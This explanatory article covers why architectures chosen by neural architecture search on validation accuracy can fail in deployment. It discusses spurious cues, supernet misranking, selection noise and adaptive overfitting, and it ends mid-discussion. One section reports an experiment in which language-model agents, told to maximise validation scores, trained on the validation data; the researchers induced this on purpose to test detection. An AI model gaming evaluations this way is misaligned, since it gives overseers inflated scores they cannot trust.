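# Spurious correlations in neural architecture search: why high validation accuracy can fail in deployment

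## How architecture search chooses a network

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the design of neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the animal in it, by passing the input through layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers traditionally decide by hand how many layers a network has, what each layer computes and which layers feed which others. A NAS program tries many designs, scores each one on data not used to train it, and returns the design with the best score. The score is a good guide when the data met in use resemble the data collected for the search, but when they differ, another design may perform better.

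Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018) divided neural architecture search into three parts: the search space, which is the set of architectures the search may choose from; the search strategy, which is the rule for proposing candidates from that set; and performance estimation, which is the way of scoring each candidate. This division was still standard when White, Safari and colleagues (2023) surveyed the field. They reported that common search spaces contain from a few thousand to more than 10²⁰ architectures. Larger spaces take much longer to explore but may contain new designs, which are rare in small spaces built from sensible human choices.

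### Architecture and weights

Take a small building block, which researchers call a cell, with three points: an input, a middle and an output. Three connections join them, from input to middle, from middle to output and from input straight to output. On each connection the search may place one of four operations:

- a 3×3 convolution, which computes each new pixel from a three-by-three patch of old ones
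- a 1×1 convolution, which recombines the values stored at a single pixel
- a skip connection, which copies its input unchanged
- a zero operation, which cuts the connection

Choosing one of four operations for each of three connections gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible architectures. An architecture specifies only which operation each connection uses. Training sets the weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside the operations, without changing the architecture. A 3×3 convolution that takes 16 values per pixel and outputs 16 has 3 × 3 × 16 × 16 = 2,304 weights (not counting optional constants), and a skip connection has none.

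*NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) describes a real search space built on this pattern. Each cell has four points and six connections, and each connection uses one of five operations, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells. Each network stacks many copies of one cell. Dong and Yang trained all of these networks on three image collections and published the results, so other researchers can test a search method by looking up scores instead of training anything.

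### The two-level objective

White and colleagues write the basic problem as follows:

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(a) = \operatorname{argmin}_{w} \ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}(w, a)$$

In this formula, $a$ is an architecture and $w$ is a setting of its weights. The training loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}(w, a)$ measures how wrong the network is on the training data, so lower is better. The expression $\operatorname{argmin}_w$ picks the weights with the lowest training loss, written $w^*(a)$. The validation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}$ measures the same error on the validation set, which is kept out of weight training and used to compare candidates. The search looks through the whole search space $\mathcal{A}$ for the architecture with the lowest validation loss. For the example cell, this means training 64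 networks, measuring each one's validation loss and keeping the network with the lowest. In practice, training only comes close to the best weights, and many searches compare accuracy instead of loss.

Keeping the training and validation data separate matters. In *DARTS*, Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) tried pooling them and fitting the architecture and weights in turn on the combined data. The best cell misclassified 4.16% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Their two-level search, which kept the data separate, had an error rate of 2.76%, and even random search did better than the pooled search, at 3.29%. They suspected that pooling had made the architecture overfit the training data.

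### How a search proposes candidates

Random search trains a random sample of architectures from the search space and keeps the one with the best validation score. White and colleagues note that 100 random trials can be expected to include an architecture in the top 1% of the space. In some popular spaces, nearly all architectures perform about equally well, so elaborate strategies do little better than the average random draw, and small differences in validation score decide which architecture is chosen.

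Evolutionary search keeps a population of trained candidates. At each step it picks a parent, usually one with a high validation score, and copies it with a small change, such as swapping a skip connection for a convolution. It then trains the altered copy, scores it and adds it to the population. Elsken and colleagues trace this approach to 1989. A widely used version from 2018, regularized evolution, discards the oldest member at each step, even if it has the best score.

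The field stayed small until Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network, the controller, to generate architectures for other networks piece by piece. They trained each finished design and used its validation accuracy as the controller's reward. Their CIFAR-10 search trained 12,800 networks, using 800 graphics processors (GPUs) at once. The searches that soon followed needed much less computation, though Liu and colleagues still cite 2,000 GPU days for one based on reinforcement learning and 3,150 for one based on evolution.

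Most of that computation went into training each candidate separately, which a supernet avoids. A supernet is one large network that contains all the candidates. For the example cell, it would hold all four operations on all three connections, so 12 operations would cover all 64 architectures. A fifth operation on each connection would raise these numbers to 15 operations and 125 architectures. The search trains the supernet once, then scores each candidate on the validation set by switching off the operations it doesn't use. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) puts the computation at roughly that of fully training a single architecture. The drawback is that the candidates share weights that none of them would have learned alone. White and colleagues use the term "rank disorder" for cases where the supernet ranks architectures differently from separate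 training.

In gradient-based search, which Liu and colleagues made popular with DARTS, each connection carries a weighted mixture of all its possible operations during the search. A set of adjustable numbers, written α, determines each operation's share. For example, values of 2, 1 and 0 for a convolution, a skip connection and a zero operation give them shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program alternates between adjusting the network's weights slightly to lower the training loss and adjusting α slightly to lower the validation loss. Each batch of validation examples therefore influences the architecture during the search, instead of only being used to grade finished designs. At the end, the program keeps the strongest operations and discards the rest. The search took 1.5 or 4 GPU days, depending on the version. Liu and colleagues then discarded the weights from the search and trained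 the chosen design from scratch, so anything learned during the search could reach the final network only through its architecture.

Language models propose candidates by writing them as program code. The *AutoBCI* paper (2026), which presents a system that designs networks for reading brain signals, describes two early examples from 2023. In EvoPrompting, a code-writing model made the changes in an evolutionary search. In GENIUS, GPT-4 proposed architectures and refined them step by step. A language model learns a great deal about network design in training, which both helps and limits its proposals. According to *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026), current models tend to reuse a narrow set of patterns from their training data and have difficulty writing complex architectures that run.

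### Searches in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems often combine these methods. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model followed by evolutionary search, and bases every choice on validation scores alone. In the first stage, the language model proposes up to eight architectures per round, the system trains each for 30% of its planned schedule, and the model receives the results. After at most 160 trials, the system fully trains the eight best designs and uses the one with the best validation score as the seed for the second stage. The language model then divides the seed into up to 20 slots, each with up to eight interchangeable parts, and regularized evolution searches for the best combination in at most 160 further trials. On one image task, the second stage cut the test error from 45.08% to 38.71%. The full system beat the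 published results on 11 of 17 tasks, though most of its results came from a single run per task.

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did away with the fixed search space. Their language-model agents ran 1,773 experiments on designs for linear attention, a form of the operation language models use to relate words to one another that takes less computation. The score averaged the improvement in loss, the improvement on a set of benchmarks, and a grade from another language model for qualities such as novelty and elegance. The system first tried designs in networks of 20 million parameters (weights). About 150 went on to networks of 340 million, where 105 set a new best, and five went on to 1.3 billion. Those five beat the baseline by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used during the search and 0.29 points on six new ones. Xu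 and colleagues take the gain on the new benchmarks as a sign that the improvements are real, but it is less than half the gain on the original ones. The search may have adapted to the original benchmarks, or the new ones may simply have left less room for improvement, and the comparison doesn't show which.

Gradient-based search is now used on language models too. *DASH* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide which layers of an existing model should keep full attention and which can use a kind that needs less computation. With all the weights frozen, a search took about 20 minutes on one GPU and used 12.3 million tokens (pieces of text), while Jet-Nemotron, a comparable project from 2025, used 200 billion in its search stages. DASH scores a candidate by how closely its output matches the original model's, with a penalty for computation, so "validation loss" does not always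 measure errors against known answers. Released products also use architecture search. NVIDIA combined it with compression to shrink a model from 120 billion parameters to 74 billion (*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB*, 2026). In the loosest form of search, a language model acts as an agent that edits the architecture or training code, runs the experiment and compares the result with the best so far, as in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) and *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026).

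### What the validation score estimates

Search methods now generate candidates differently, but the validation set still usually comes from the same collection of images as the training set. Zoph and Le drew 5,000 validation images at random from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and trained on the other 45,000. Liu and colleagues held out half of the 50,000, and Dong and Yang also split them into two halves.

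A random split makes the comparison fair in one respect, because neither part is systematically harder or different in kind. But it also means that the validation score measures accuracy only on data like the training data. Suppose a conservation group randomly splits 50,000 photographs from cameras in one forest, searches for an architecture, and installs the resulting network in cameras on a savanna. The training and validation photographs show the same trees in the same light and come from the same make of camera. A high validation score is therefore evidence of in-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on further photographs from that forest. More forest photographs would make the estimate more precise but would add no information about the savanna.

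A deployment shift occurs when the data in use follow a distribution $Q$ that differs from the distribution $P$ of the collected training and validation data. The validation loss estimates the average error under $P$, and the two-level objective does not include $Q$. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2021) point out in *NAS-OoD* that conventional searches, which take their validation data from a random split of the training data, rely on test data following the same distribution and may overfit when it does not. Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2026) hold in *HERCULES* that accuracy on data from an unchanged distribution is not enough for a system in real use. Some shifts blur the picture or add noise, while others remove a spurious cue, a property such as the background that predicted the right answer only in the collected data.

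### Comparing two rankings

A shift that lowers every candidate's accuracy by 20 points does no harm to the choice of architecture, since the best candidate is still the best. The harm comes when the order changes. Kendall's tau, written τ, measures how far two scores put the same candidates in the same order. *SGAS* (2019), a paper on a gradient-based search method, gives the formula:

$$\tau = \frac{N_c - N_d}{\tfrac{1}{2}n(n-1)}$$

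Here $n$ is the number of candidates, and the bottom line counts the pairs that they form. $N_c$ is the number of concordant pairs, which both scores put in the same order, and $N_d$ is the number of discordant pairs, which they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 no overall agreement and −1 exact reversal. Four architectures with invented scores show how it works:

| Architecture | Validation accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
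|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 71% |
| B | 93% | 78% |
| C | 92% | 74% |
| D | 90% | 69% |

Four architectures form six pairs. A ranks above B and C on the validation set but below both after the shift, so two pairs are discordant. The other four pairs keep their order, so τ = (4 − 2) / 6, or about 0.33. The rankings agree on most pairs, but the search would still pick A, whose accuracy after the shift is 71%, while a random choice among the four would average 73%.

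Architectures can rank differently during the search than after full training, even when the data doesn't shift. For DARTS, *SGAS* reports a rank correlation (τ) of only 0.16 between the two rankings, and −0.29 for a second version of the method. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) tracked one supernet over its last ten passes through the training data and found that its agreement with the true ranking varied between 0.1 and 0.7, so when training stops can change which architecture is chosen.

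Training each architecture separately removes that source of error. Dong and Yang did this and found a high correlation between validation and test accuracy within each of their three image collections. The correlation was lower between collections, and it fell sharply among only the best-performing architectures, the group from which a search chooses its network.

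## Spurious correlations and the other reasons a validation gain can disappear

A spurious correlation is only one of several reasons a winning architecture can lose its lead after the search. These problems need different remedies, and more validation data fixes only some of them.

### Core features, spurious cues and environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical network trained to tell cows from camels. Most cows in the training pictures stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so the network can score well by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then mislabels a cow on a sandy beach.

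An environment is a setting in which people collect data, such as a country, a hospital or a make of camera. In the example, 80% of the cows from one country and 90% of those from another stand in green pastures. The link between green and cow is strong in both countries, but its strength differs, a sign that it may not hold in a third. Shuffling the pictures together before splitting them at random hides this difference. If each country supplies the same number of cows, about 85% of the cows in both the training and validation sets will be on grass.

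To make this exact, let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of environments of interest, including those where the network will be used. A feature $\phi(X)$ is any property that a network could compute from an input $X$, and $Y$ is the label. The feature is a core feature if it helps to predict the label and if, for every two environments $e$ and $e'$ in $\mathcal{E}$ and every value $h$ that occurs in both,

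$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid \phi(X) = h] = \mathbb{E}_{e'}[Y \mid \phi(X) = h]$$

For a binary label coded as 1 or 0, each side of the equality is the probability that the label is 1 given the feature. A spurious cue predicts the label in the collected data but violates the equality somewhere in $\mathcal{E}$.

Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical example. A first input, $X_1$, is random with variance σ². The target $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of variance σ², and a second input, $X_2$, equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. One environment has σ² = 10 and another has σ² = 20. If only $X_1$ is used to predict $Y$, its best weight is 1 in both environments. If both inputs are used, the best weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ are about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Minimising error therefore leads to heavy reliance on $X_2$, the spurious cue, rather than $X_1$,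 the core feature. This is the right choice in these data because $X_2$ is much less noisy. But in a new environment where $X_2$ is always a million, regardless of $Y$, predictions using the first environment's weights would be wrong by about 900,000.

For images, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses a simple model in which the label and cue are correlated in the training data but independent in the test data. Suppose there are two equally common classes and the cue matches the label in 95% of the collected images. A network that uses only the cue scores 95% on the validation set and 50% in deployment.

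### Two hard cases

Suppose a network has to recognise ducks, and ducks appear on water and other birds on land in the same proportions at every site where it will run. The background is then a core feature under the definition above, although water doesn't make a bird a duck. Under a causal definition, the background is spurious. In *DDB* (2025), a paper on correcting for spurious correlations in image collections, core features causally determine the correct label, while spurious features correlate with it mainly because of peculiarities of the dataset, as long hair does with blond hair in a collection of celebrity photographs. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, calls a correlation spurious when it is coincidental or due to an outside variable.

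Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, distinguish the two definitions with an example. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night are correlated because the moon's phase drives both. Neither causes the other, yet a model could predict tides fairly well from the light at night. For architecture search, the definition by stability is more useful because it depends on whether accuracy drops. A network that uses the water as a cue loses no accuracy as long as the pattern holds at every site.

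Its weakness is that the answer depends on the list of sites. If the list gains a farmyard where ducks walk on land, the water becomes a spurious cue, even though the training pictures are the same. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found that 126 judged correlations by whether they generalise, while only 12 used causal definitions. However, researchers rarely specified which distributions a correlation had to generalise to. Requiring a correlation to hold in every conceivable distribution would make all correlations spurious.

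The other hard case is a cue that causes the label in only one environment. For example, a network might predict which patients will go to intensive care. One hospital has a rule that sends everyone over 80 there, so age causes the label, but a second hospital has no such rule. A causal link makes a prediction safe only where the same mechanism operates, and a purely causal definition gives no single answer for the two hospitals together. By the definition above, age is a spurious cue for a network that will serve both hospitals and a core feature for one that will serve only the first. Arjovsky and colleagues leave such cases out of their worked example, where a new environment may change how the inputs arise and how noisy the target is, but not the rule that turns $X_1$ into $Y$.

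### Splitting the loss

Let $V$ be the winner's validation accuracy, $F$ its accuracy on fresh data from the same distribution, and $D$ its accuracy in deployment. The total loss splits into two parts:

$$V - D = (V - F) + (F - D)$$

The first part arises without any change in the data, and the second comes from the deployment shift. The same split works for the winner's gain over a baseline, meaning an architecture that the researchers fixed before the search. In this invented example, the gain is in percentage points:

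| | Validation | Fresh data, same distribution | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search winner | 94% | 92% | 78% |
| Baseline | 91% | 91% | 80% |
| Gain | +3 | +1 | −2 |

The winner's accuracy falls by 16 points, 2 before the shift and 14 because of it. The baseline also loses 11 points to the shift, so most of the winner's fall has no bearing on the choice of architecture. The winner's gain over the baseline shrinks by 2 points before the shift and by 3 more after it, which leaves the search with the worse network.

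Five causes can produce such a result:

| Cause | What goes wrong | Where the loss appears | Does it survive an infinitely large validation set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection noise | The winner was lucky in which examples the set contains | $V - F$ | No |
| Repeated reuse | Earlier scores steer later candidates towards quirks of the set | $V - F$ | No |
| Supernet misranking | Shared weights put the candidates in the wrong order | Between the supernet score and accuracy after retraining | Yes |
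| Shared spurious cue | Training and validation data contain the same unreliable correlation | $F - D$ | Yes |
| Harder inputs | Blur, noise or poor light hides the core features | $F - D$ | Yes |

With infinitely many validation examples from the same distribution, each score would equal the network's true in-distribution accuracy. The search could no longer favor networks that scored well by chance or fit quirks of the validation set. But a supernet would still score candidates with shared weights, so even an exact score might not match a candidate's accuracy after training on its own. Cows would also still tend to appear on grass, so a network could still score well by using the grass to identify them.

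Where supernet misranking belongs in the split depends on how $V$ is measured. If $V$ is the winner's score inside the supernet, the loss is part of $V - F$. If the researchers retrain the winner and measure $V$ again, $V - F$ may be close to zero even though the search missed a better architecture. Harder inputs, such as foggy pictures, erase the winner's lead only if they lower its accuracy much more than its rivals'.

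### Selection noise in numbers

Take 1,000 candidates that are all truly 85% accurate and score each on 10,000 examples, with independent errors. The standard error of one score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0036$$

or 0.36 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard errors above the mean, and 3.24 × 0.36 is about 1.2. The winner therefore scores about 86.2%, and the whole gain disappears on fresh data.

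The number of examples matters more than the number of candidates. With only 100 candidates the excess would still be 0.9 points, while 1,000,000 examples would cut it to about 0.1. The calculation is also pessimistic in two respects. First, real candidates are scored on the same validation images and tend to misclassify the same hard ones. This shared luck moves all the scores together without favouring any candidate. If the errors of any two candidates had a correlation of 0.75, the excess would halve. Second, real candidates differ in quality. If their true accuracies varied around 85% with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner's score would be only about 0.4 points too high, and the winner would truly be about 3 points better than average. Selection noise is therefore most serious in search spaces where nearly all architectures perform alike.

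A validation gain can also come from luck in training, because the same architecture can vary in accuracy with its random starting weights. The gain lasts if engineers deploy the same trained weights, but they lose it if they retrain. Biderman and Scheirer (2020), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*, criticise the field for often ignoring random seeds and statistical significance. In the worst cases, they write, researchers fail to notice that a method doesn't beat a trivial baseline.

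### How DARTS fills a network with skip connections

The best-studied case of supernet misranking involves DARTS, a gradient-based search method. In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) ran DARTS on smaller versions of its search space, which should have been easier. In one, each connection could be either a 3×3 separable convolution, which needs less computation than a standard one, or a skip connection. DARTS chose skip connections almost everywhere. In another, the choice was between the same convolution and an operation that replaces its input with random noise, and DARTS chose noise for five of the eight operations in a cell.

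The supernet's validation error fell as it should, but a network made mostly of skip connections has few weights to learn with. After retraining from scratch, the design from the convolution-or-skip space misclassified 4.85% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 3.66% for a random search that also used a supernet. Zela and colleagues also built a space of 81 architectures and trained every one, so they could compare DARTS's choices with the best one. DARTS came close to it, but after about 40 passes through the data the architectures it chose got worse, while the supernet's validation error settled at a low level.

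Their explanation starts from the last step of the search, when DARTS rounds the supernet's mixture of operations, weighted by α, to single operations. If the validation loss rises steeply around the best mixture, rounding increases the loss a lot. They measured the steepness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss with respect to α. Across 24 architectures from one search space, this eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.87 with the test error after retraining.

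This led to a stopping rule that ends the search when the smoothed eigenvalue has grown by more than a third within five passes through the data, and returns the architecture from before the rise. In the convolution-or-skip space, the rule reduced the average test error over three runs from 4.42% to 3.41%. The usual remedy for overfitting, stopping when validation error rises, would not have worked because validation error kept falling.

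Stronger regularisation of the supernet's weights, which discourages them from fitting the training data too closely, also helped. Zela and colleagues found the clearest evidence of misranking when they tested this remedy on another task, estimating depth from two views of a scene. They ran the search with six strengths of data augmentation (random changes to the training images). The search with the lowest supernet error, 3.28, produced a network with a test error of 3.37. The search with the highest supernet error, 7.45, produced the best network, with a test error of 2.33.

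Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, attribute most of the problem to how DARTS selects the final architecture from the trained supernet. In a search space where each edge can be a convolution or a skip connection, the skip connection had the larger architecture weight on 12 of 14 edges. Yet on half of the edges, the supernet performed better when they kept the convolution and trained the remaining supernet further.

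They argue that a well-trained supernet naturally gives skip connections large shares, because its layers behave like successive corrections to one estimate. As evidence, they swapped two connections in every cell of a trained supernet, and its accuracy fell only from 88% to 81%. Swapping layers in an older kind of network without skip connections cut accuracy from 93% to 10%. A skip connection passes on the combined estimate so far, which is already close to the target, while a single convolution's output is further away. The best mixture therefore gives the skip connection more weight, and this weight grows as the supernet improves. The skip connection is useful in the mixture, but it isn't necessarily a good choice on its own.

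Wang and colleagues instead removed each operation on a connection in turn, kept the one whose removal hurt the supernet's accuracy most, and briefly trained the supernet again before moving to the next connection. In the convolution-or-skip space, the error fell from 4.85% to 2.79%. In the NAS-Bench-201 space, it fell from 45.7% to 11.89%, and to 6.20% when they also held all the shares equal during the search. The first two results support their account because the new rule worked on supernets that DARTS had trained in the ordinary way. The third suggests that learning the shares had also damaged the NAS-Bench-201 supernet, though in the original DARTS space equal shares did slightly worse than learned ones.

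*Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (2025) adds another cause. Skip connections need no training, so they give consistent outputs from the start and gain an advantage before the convolutions have learned anything useful. Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2025), in *Architecture-Aware Minimization (A²M)*, list many later fixes. Some versions of DARTS end the search early, some penalise any operation that dominates, and one adds a skip connection so that the candidates compete on more equal terms. Their method steers α towards regions where small changes to the architecture have little effect, and they report that it improves test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 3.6% across several versions of DARTS.

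Supernets that don't use gradients to choose the architecture can also misrank candidates. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Pi-NAS*, trace this to two kinds of instability. A shared layer receives different inputs depending on which candidate is active, and training different candidates changes its weights in conflicting ways. They compared supernet scores with accuracy after separate training and found a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.14 to 0.45 for five earlier methods and 0.79 for their own. The comparison covered only 13 architectures, five of which their own search had picked, so the exact values are uncertain.

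All of these failures can occur without a spurious cue. The designs did badly on the CIFAR-10 test images even though those images come from the same distribution as the validation images.

### Failure under a shift without a spurious correlation

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Contamination* that a network can fail when the background changes even if the background was unrelated to the label in training. A network that fails this way therefore may not have learned to predict the label from the background.

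In their model, each input is a sum of core features, whose sign depends on the label, and background features, which are independent of the label. The core features alone are enough to predict every label. The shift changes only the background features, which have values between 0 and 1 during training and between −1 and 0 afterward.

The proof concerns a small network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Early in training, many neurons come to respond to only one class, such as cows. Cow pictures then increase such a neuron's weights on everything they contain, including the background. Camel pictures with the same background would reduce the background weights, but the neuron outputs zero for camels, so these pictures don't change its weights. The background weights therefore grow. A linear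 network has no such cut-off, so the two effects cancel out, and Zhang and colleagues proved that its background weights stay close to zero.

The background does harm when it changes sign. Suppose the core features contribute 1 to a neuron's sum and the background contributes 0.6, for a total of 1.6. After the shift, the total is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the neuron responds only a quarter as strongly to the same cow. If the background had contributed more than 1, the neuron would output zero after the shift, and the evidence from the core features would be lost too. In the proof, the error on data like the training data approaches zero, while the error after the shift stays large.

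To test whether something similar happens in large networks, Zhang and colleagues trained new image networks to copy the internal representations of CLIP, a model that performs well under many shifts. The copies did about as well as CLIP on familiar data. On shifted versions of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, they closed only about half of the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and CLIP. The argument is that spurious correlations in CLIP's representations should have hurt CLIP and its copies alike. This is good evidence that something else contributes to the gap, but it doesn't establish how much of the gap feature contamination explains.

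In the split of the loss, feature contamination belongs to $F - D$. It resembles harder inputs more than a broken cue, though the core features remain clearly visible. More validation data from the same distribution would not reveal it. A test that only swaps backgrounds cannot distinguish it from reliance on a spurious cue unless the researchers also know whether the background predicted the label in the collected data.

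### A reversal with several possible causes

The causes can be hard to separate. In *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets*, Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) designed networks by hand for ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated robot follows written instructions to do household tasks. They chose the design with the highest success rate in validation rooms that were absent from the training data. It completed 13.8% of tasks in those rooms, and a rival network completed 12.55%. In a separate set of new rooms that the benchmark's organisers reserve for testing, the chosen network completed 8.57% and the rival 15.43%.

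Luck could explain the original lead of 1.25 points, since success rates varied by about 3 points between training runs that differed only in the random seed. Kim and colleagues suspect that their design choices had overfitted the validation rooms. The test rooms also look different from the validation rooms by design, so a visual cue may have stopped working, or the new rooms may have been harder for this network than for its rival. Testing on fresh tasks in the validation rooms would have supplied the missing value of $F$, which is needed to tell how much of the lead would have disappeared without a change of rooms.

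## Overfitting from repeated use of one validation set

Selection noise, the part of the top candidate's score that is due to luck, arises even when a search chooses all its candidates before scoring any. Most searches use earlier scores to choose later candidates, so the candidates can gradually fit chance patterns in the validation set.

As an extreme example, suppose the labels of 10,000 validation examples are coin flips, so every network's true accuracy is 50%. If a search generates 1,000 networks that guess at random, the best will score about 51.6% by chance. Suppose the search then reverses every answer of each network that scored below 50% and combines all 1,000 networks by majority vote. Each network is now right on about 50.4% of the validation examples, and the vote is right on about 60% of them, but on fresh examples the vote is still right only half the time. The search uses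 no labels directly, only whether each network scored above or below 50%.

A search that keeps small, lucky improvements and builds on them does a weaker version of the same thing, although nobody designs networks this way on purpose.

Those ten extra points come from chance patterns found only in those 10,000 examples. A spurious cue, by contrast, also appears in new data from the same distribution, so a network that relies on it keeps its accuracy until the distribution shifts in deployment.

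### A bound on the gap

How far a search can overfit depends on how much information about the validation set reaches the final network. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a bound from earlier work by Dwork and colleagues to make this exact. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\sup_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left| \hat{R}_{\mathrm{val}}(h_m) - R(h_m) \right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

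The terms are as follows:

- $\mathcal{M}$ is a list of possible descriptions, fixed before anyone looks at the validation set, and $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of descriptions on it.
- $h_m$ is the network that results from description $m$. Building it may require the training data but not the validation data.
- $\hat{R}_{\mathrm{val}}(h_m)$ is the network's average loss on the validation set, where each example's loss lies between 0 and 1.
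- $R(h_m)$ is its expected loss on new data from the same distribution.
- $n$ is the number of validation examples.
- $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails, for example 0.05.

The symbol sup means the limit holds for the worst description on the list, so it also holds for whichever one the search picks.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. For a single network fixed in advance, the chance that its validation loss is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With $|\mathcal{M}|$ possible networks, the chance that any of them is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $|\mathcal{M}|$ times that bound. Setting this product equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the right-hand side.

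Picking one of 1,000 fixed networks takes about 10 bits of information, so in the coin-flip example the bound is 2.3 percentage points (with $\delta$ = 0.05). The majority vote depends on 1,000 yes-or-no answers, which allow $2^{1000}$ different results, or 1,000 bits, so the bound rises to 18.7 points. The actual gains were 1.6 and 10 points. The bound grows with the square root of the number of bits needed to describe the result and shrinks with the square root of the number of validation examples.

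In conventional architecture search, if engineers retrain the chosen design from scratch on the training data alone, with settings fixed in advance, the description consists only of the choice of architecture, however many times the search used the validation set. With the 15,625 cells of NAS-Bench-201 and 25,000 validation images, the bound is 1.6 points. Even for a search space of 10²⁰ architectures, it is only 3.2 points. A gap of that size could still change which architecture ranks first, since the best candidates often differ by less, but it could not explain a fall of 15 points in deployment.

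An agent that writes its own code has no fixed list of architectures to choose from, so Bertran and colleagues measure the description in tokens. If a message has at most $B$ tokens from a vocabulary of $|V|$, then $\ln|\mathcal{M}|$ is at most $(B+1)\ln|V|$. With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation examples, the resulting bound is about 20 percentage points, too loose to be useful in practice. Bertran and colleagues point out that it counts every possible string of tokens, although very few describe a sensible way to train a network.

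### Short prompts and one-bit feedback

Bertran and colleagues therefore tested directly whether short descriptions were enough. Their eight datasets covered census records, synthetic gene-expression data, film reviews, image classification (two datasets), image generation, language modelling and human preferences between chatbot answers. They used three agents, all instances of Claude Opus. The explorer edited training code, trained models and received their validation scores. A second agent condensed the explorer's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. The reproducer received only this prompt, some starter code and the training data. One 63-token prompt for CIFAR-10 gave the number of channels in each layer, the dropout rate, the learning rate and the batch size.

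The explorer set a new best validation score 41 times across the eight datasets. At 38 of these checkpoints, the reproducer's model came within 5% of the explorer's validation score or beat it, with both 32 and 64 tokens. Reproducers given an empty prompt did only about as well as the explorer's first model, so the prompts carried useful information.

The 5% margin is generous enough that the test could miss a few points of overfitting, because an explorer with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 would count as reproduced at just over 89%. More direct evidence comes from holdout data, which nobody used to train models or to guide or end the search. The explorer's holdout scores stayed close to its validation scores on all eight datasets.

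In a second experiment, the explorer received, instead of a score for each model, a single bit indicating whether the model had beaten the best so far. Bertran and colleagues call this the ladder mechanism, after a similar scheme from 2015. The explorer's holdout results were as good as with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets.

One-bit feedback also gives a much tighter bound, because most of the answers are "no". With 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the first of which is automatic, about 14 million possible sequences of answers lead to the seventh improvement, or about 24 bits. With 5,000 validation examples, the bound is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. A version of the bound designed for classification accuracy gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification datasets, where the observed gaps between validation and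 holdout were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

Bertran and colleagues induced overfitting to check that their method could detect it. They told explorers to maximise validation performance above all else and let them read the validation examples and labels. For some tasks they also added wrong labels or shrank the validation set (to 200 images for CIFAR-10). At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Reproducers with 128-token prompts fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38 of these checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64.

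These explorers overfitted by training on the validation data, for instance by mixing it into the training set. This is much cruder than the gradual adaptation in the coin-flip example, so the high detection rate may not hold for subtler cases. The ordinary runs, which made up to several hundred attempts per task, are better evidence of what happens when only the validation scores are reused, and they showed very little overfitting. The guarantee also assumes that the language model had not memorised validation examples before the experiment, which is hard to verify for public datasets.

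### Overfitting or unreliable scores?

Agents in machine-learning competitions seemed to show much more overfitting. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 22 tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions and awards medals for high rankings. The agents scored each solution by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. For one agent, the medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising over 24 hours, while its medal rate on the test data levelled off and then fell slightly.

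Toledo and colleagues then measured how many more medals the agents would have won by choosing the solution with the best test score. They summarise the gain as 9 to 13 percentage points, but their detailed results give 9 to 11.6 points when the agents used the test score only to choose the final solution. When the agents also used it throughout the search, the gain was 9.4 to 16.6 points, depending on the agent.

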